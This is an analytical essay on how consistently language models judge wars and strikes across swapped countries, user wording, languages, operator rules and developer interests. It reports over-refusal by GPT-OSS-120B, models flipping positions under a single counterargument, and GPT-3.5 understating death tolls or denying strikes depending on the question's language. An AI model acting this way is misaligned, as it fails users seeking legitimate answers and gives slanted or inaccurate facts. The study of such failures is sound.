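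A model's knowledge of real countries can still distort the results of a swap test. The Chinese model Qwen3.5-397B analysed the apartment-building scenario as described when Saudi Arabia was the attacker, but when Yemen was the attacker, the model first objected that Yemen's forces had no way to drop such bombs. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-122B, rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% of the pairs about states in conflict or tension. Its answers became more consistent between the two countries when Abboud and colleagues told it to assume that the stated facts were accurate. An assistant should doubt an implausible report of a real event, but a user who says "suppose" wants the scenario analysed as stated.

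Other differences could not be justified this way. When asked to classify the forced recruitment of 3,500 children as soldiers, Mistral Small 3.2 discussed genocide when Azerbaijan was the recruiter but not when Armenia was. The two answers began almost identically, so a reader who skimmed them would have missed the difference.

The raw scores exaggerate how much a model's answers depend on the country, because the answers vary anyway. When the researchers reworded only the opening line of a prompt, the two answers differed by an average of 2.54 points on their 15-point scale. Swapping the countries produced an average difference of 3.78 points, so about two-thirds of that difference had nothing to do with the countries. When the answers favored one country, they favored Ukraine over Russia in 86% of cases and Israel over Iran in 89%. Some of this lean may come from the grader, Claude Opus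 4.5. In a smaller sample, the figure for Israel fell from 87% to 64% when the researchers hid the countries' names from the grader.

An unhelpful model can also get a low score. GPT-OSS-120B had the most even results of the seven models, partly because it refused 21% of the prompts about states in conflict or tension, usually refusing both versions of a prompt.

### The user's wording and loyalties

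Users seldom ask in neutral terms. One may ask why a government "murdered" the people on a boat, and another how it "stopped the terrorists". Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested how much such differences change models' answers. They asked nine models about 24 political issues. In 45 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, the model switched sides when they added a short argument against its original position. It switched in 27 when they only reversed the wording, for example by asking whether Russia was "unjustified" instead of "justified".

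A short opposing argument changed the small Mistral-7B's position on 14 issues and GPT-5's on three. GPT-5 first said that demands for democracy had driven the Arab Spring, then denied it after reading one brief counterargument. But when asked which side was justified in the war between Russia and Ukraine that began in 2022, every model except Mistral-7B supported Ukraine in most of its answers, whichever method the researchers used. Models may change their answers less when the published record is one-sided, though whether a side was justified is a broader question than whether it acted legally.

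When a user objects with a new fact, such as that the host government had invited the foreign forces, an assistant should check the fact and reconsider its conclusion. It should not change its conclusion just because the user repeats the government's argument more forcefully or uses a loaded word such as "murdered", since neither adds a fact or changes the legal test.

Abboud and colleagues opened some prompts with a line introducing the user as a law student from the attacking or the attacked country. On a scale from −1 to 1, the models' answers shifted towards the user's country by an average of only 0.03 to 0.12, and the shift was statistically significant for just one of the seven models. Many individual answers did change, but in opposite directions that largely cancelled out in the average. Depending on the model, 12% to 33% of answer pairs shifted towards the user's country and 7%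 to 23% shifted away. Some of this was probably ordinary variation, since almost any change to a prompt alters the answer.

*ConsistencyAI* measured how consistently models gave the same facts to people from different demographic groups. Scores varied more between models on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict than on any other topic, ranging from 0.49 to 0.92. Mistral Medium 3.1, which gave some empty or invalid answers, scored lowest.

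An assistant may reasonably adjust its tone and level of detail to the user's situation. Someone whose relatives live near the target needs a gentler answer than a student revising for an exam, and the student may want the case law. Both should get the same casualty figures, legal test and conclusion.

Consistency is harder when a user demands a one-word answer, because a small change in emphasis can turn a "yes" into a "no". When Alali and colleagues asked models directly who was justified in the Kashmir dispute, only OpenAI's o3-mini was neutral, and each of their four ways of changing the prompt made it take a side. If the conditions for a verdict are met, an assistant can give one word, such as "unlawful" for Russia's invasion of Ukraine. For other cases it needs at least two more words, "disputed" when lawyers disagree about the rule and "unknown" when a decisive fact is missing. If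 the user insists on yes or no in those cases, the assistant should explain in a sentence why neither is accurate, and do the same for every government in the same legal position.

### The language of the question

The language a user writes in can change the facts an assistant reports. Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5 how many people died in each of 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds. They repeated each question 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the language of the people attacked. The reported death tolls were on average 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish.

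GPT-3.5 was also more likely to deny a strike, or describe a different event, in the attacker's language, doing so 50 times in Hebrew and seven times in Arabic. In Turkish, it often answered questions about Turkish airstrikes with an account of the PKK, the Kurdish armed group, killing 13 Turkish captives in a cave. When the researchers asked more generally what had happened, the Arabic answers mentioned dead children six times as often as the Hebrew ones, and the Hebrew answers used "terrorist" more than six times as often as the Arabic ones. These differences could change a legal answer because they concern who was at the target.

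GPT-3.5's death tolls were too high in both Hebrew and Arabic when compared with Arabic news reports from the days after each strike, so an average of the two would still have been wrong. Steinert and Kazenwadel think the model confused the strikes with deadlier ones or with running totals. A small rerun with GPT-4 showed the same pattern, but both models are now very old and answered without searching the web.

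Later studies have looked mostly at opinions instead of death tolls, and their results differ on how much language matters. Alali and colleagues asked seven models about seven disputes in the languages of both sides, and the model's position reversed in 37% of cases. GPT-4o-mini, for example, supported Greece's claims to Aegean islands when asked in Greek and Turkey's when asked in Turkish. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) found that models were unlikely to change their position on a country when the language changed. Different questions and models may explain the difference.

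The largest and most recent test suggests that the language of a question now affects the strength of an answer more than its direction. In September 2026, Chupilkin had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate their agreement, in 112 languages, with 20 statements about the war in Ukraine, half favouring Russia's view and half Ukraine's (*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, 2026). On a scale from −100 (entirely pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (entirely pro-Russian), the average was −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian and −43 in Mandarin. The average was pro-Ukrainian in every language, and weakest in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic, at −27.

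The scores were more favourable to Russia in the languages of countries whose governments had supported Ukraine less in UN votes. Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda may have entered the training data, but did not trace any. Weak translation could also explain the results in rare languages, because a model may give a middling score to a statement it processes poorly. The translations were checked only automatically. Most of the statements concern motives, sanctions and peace terms, so the test doesn't show whether a model would describe Article 51 differently in Russian.

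Missing news can harm a user more than a slanted opinion. ADL's *Lost in Translation* compared English and Persian answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in March 2026, during the Iran war. In English, Gemini named the war and mentioned American casualties, but in Persian it discussed what the United States might do if a conflict broke out. ChatGPT's English answers contained nearly 300 links, while its Persian answers contained none. The ADL campaigns against antisemitism, and many of its judgements concern how firmly the chatbots rejected antisemitic claims. Its findings on links and on whether answers acknowledged the war depend much less on its point of view.

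An assistant should explain legal terms in the user's language and can add local sources the user can read. The death toll, order of events, legal test and degree of confidence should stay the same in every language. To keep them the same, an assistant can search in the languages of both sides, whichever language the question is in, and developers can test in those languages too.

### The Pentagon's chatbot

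The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the War Department, opened GenAI.mil, a chatbot platform for its staff, in December 2025. The department said the platform's first model was Google's Gemini for Government. Soon after the launch, an anonymous user posted a screenshot on Reddit. The user had described a commander who destroys a boat suspected of carrying drugs, then orders a second missile to kill two survivors clinging to the wreckage. The chatbot replied that the second order was "unambiguously illegal" and that a service member would have to disobey it.

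Wilkins reports in *Hegseth’s New Pentagon AI* that the news site Straight Arrow News spotted the post and contacted a military source with access to the platform, who got a similar answer. Above the Law's *Pentagon Unveils New GenAI Platform* comments on the same post without adding reporting. The evidence is therefore one screenshot and one unnamed source. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because, according to Joint Base San Antonio, the site is open only to people with a military access card on the department's unclassified network. The exchange is plausible, but the reports don't show how often the chatbot answers that way.

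The headline on Wilkins's article overstates the evidence by saying that the chatbot was telling personnel the actual strike was illegal. The chatbot had judged a hypothetical strike in which the men were clinging to wreckage, but their position in the real case was disputed. The chatbot's answer was correct on the facts it was given and matched the department's law of war manual.

An operator such as the Pentagon may have good reasons to restrict a chatbot. It could limit the chatbot to paperwork, have it consult the department's manuals first, or have it refer soldiers to a military lawyer instead of advising on particular orders. None of these restrictions makes the chatbot say anything false, and soldiers can look elsewhere if it tells them what it won't discuss.

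The operator should not have the chatbot misstate the law, or assess other countries' strikes in detail while describing the operator's own as too complicated to judge. Swapping the governments' names is a quick way to check whether an instruction favours one of them. "Do not assess any current military operation" applies to every government, whereas "do not criticise our operations" protects one. A ban on advice about the operator's own orders also singles out one government, but it does so because the soldiers asking have to act on the answer, not to protect the government's reputation. The ban should cover advice that an order is lawful as well as advice that it is unlawful.

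OpenAI's rules give operators more freedom than this by letting them have an assistant argue for one side. That does little harm in a debating app, where users know the arguments are one-sided. On a government's public information service, people could easily mistake advocacy for an impartial answer, so the operator should tell them which side the assistant is arguing.

### Governments' rules on neutrality

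The main federal rule on neutrality in the United States is an executive order of July 2025, under which agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be a nonpartisan tool, without partisan judgements that its developer has deliberately built in. The order mainly targets "diversity, equity and inclusion" and does not mention war.

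A conditional answer fits both principles well, because it states the known facts, identifies what is missing and applies the same test to everyone. The risk is that the executive branch enforces the order, and when the question is about an American strike, it is both the customer judging the model's neutrality and a party to the dispute. An official could call it ideological to say that most international lawyers consider the Iran strikes illegal. The developer could respond with swap-test results showing that its model applies the same standard to Russia and Pakistan. The order covers only what agencies buy, but a company that sells one model to everyone may find it easier to adjust the answers for all its customers.

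China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that endangers national security or harms the country's image. They also require providers to make their content more accurate and to prevent discrimination based on nationality. A truthful answer about an unlawful Chinese use of force could satisfy those last two duties and still break the rule against harming the country's image.

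Some Chinese models treat China differently. Alali and colleagues found that DeepSeek supported the Chinese government's position on the South China Sea, while the other eight models opposed it. In the swap tests, the two Qwen3.5 models were 1.63 and 2.43 points less consistent on the 15-point scale when China was one of the countries. But MiniMax-M2.7, which is also Chinese, showed no comparable gap, so a model's country of origin is a poor substitute for testing it.

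National laws may force a developer to offer different services in different countries. If the law in one country prevents an assistant from discussing a strike, the assistant should decline openly and, where it can, explain that the law restricts what it can say. It should not tell users in that country that the strike was lawful while telling users elsewhere that it was not.

### When the developer has a stake

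AI developers also do business with governments that use force. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that the Pentagon awarded as much as $800 million to developers including OpenAI, Google and xAI. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that US forces had used Claude in the operation to capture Maduro. If so, someone who asks Claude whether that raid was legal is asking about an operation in which Anthropic's product was used.

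Anthropic's interest does not always favour the same side. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026), its $200 million Pentagon contract collapsed because the company would not let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human involvement, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) reported in August that a federal judge had struck down the label. The judge, who sits in Northern California, called it "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026).

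On 25 September, however, Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the court had upheld Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) identifies the court as the DC Circuit and notes that one judge dissented. A sceptical user could therefore suspect Claude of defending the raid to win back a customer, or of condemning it because Anthropic is in a legal fight with the Pentagon.

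People expect others who give opinions to disclose such an interest, which is a reason for an assistant to do the same. A newspaper that reports on its owner's business normally mentions the connection, so readers can decide how much to trust the article. But a disclosure on every answer about any war would soon become boilerplate, and knowing about a general military contract does little to help the user assess one strike. An assistant may also not know about its developer's contracts if they are secret or newer than its training data.

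A reasonable rule would be for an assistant to disclose its developer's connection to an operation when that connection is specific and public, or when the user asks. For the Maduro raid, Claude could add one sentence saying that its developer has been in a legal dispute with the Pentagon and that US forces reportedly used Claude in the operation. Developers would have to supply this information and keep it up to date, since an assistant that guesses about its developer's contracts may get them wrong.

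The disclosure should not change the legal conclusion in either direction. Users cannot tell from the disclosure whether the interest affected the answer, but researchers can look for signs that it did. They could ask Claude and models whose developers have different ties to the Pentagon about a raid with the same facts as the one on Caracas, vary which government carried it out, and compare the answers.
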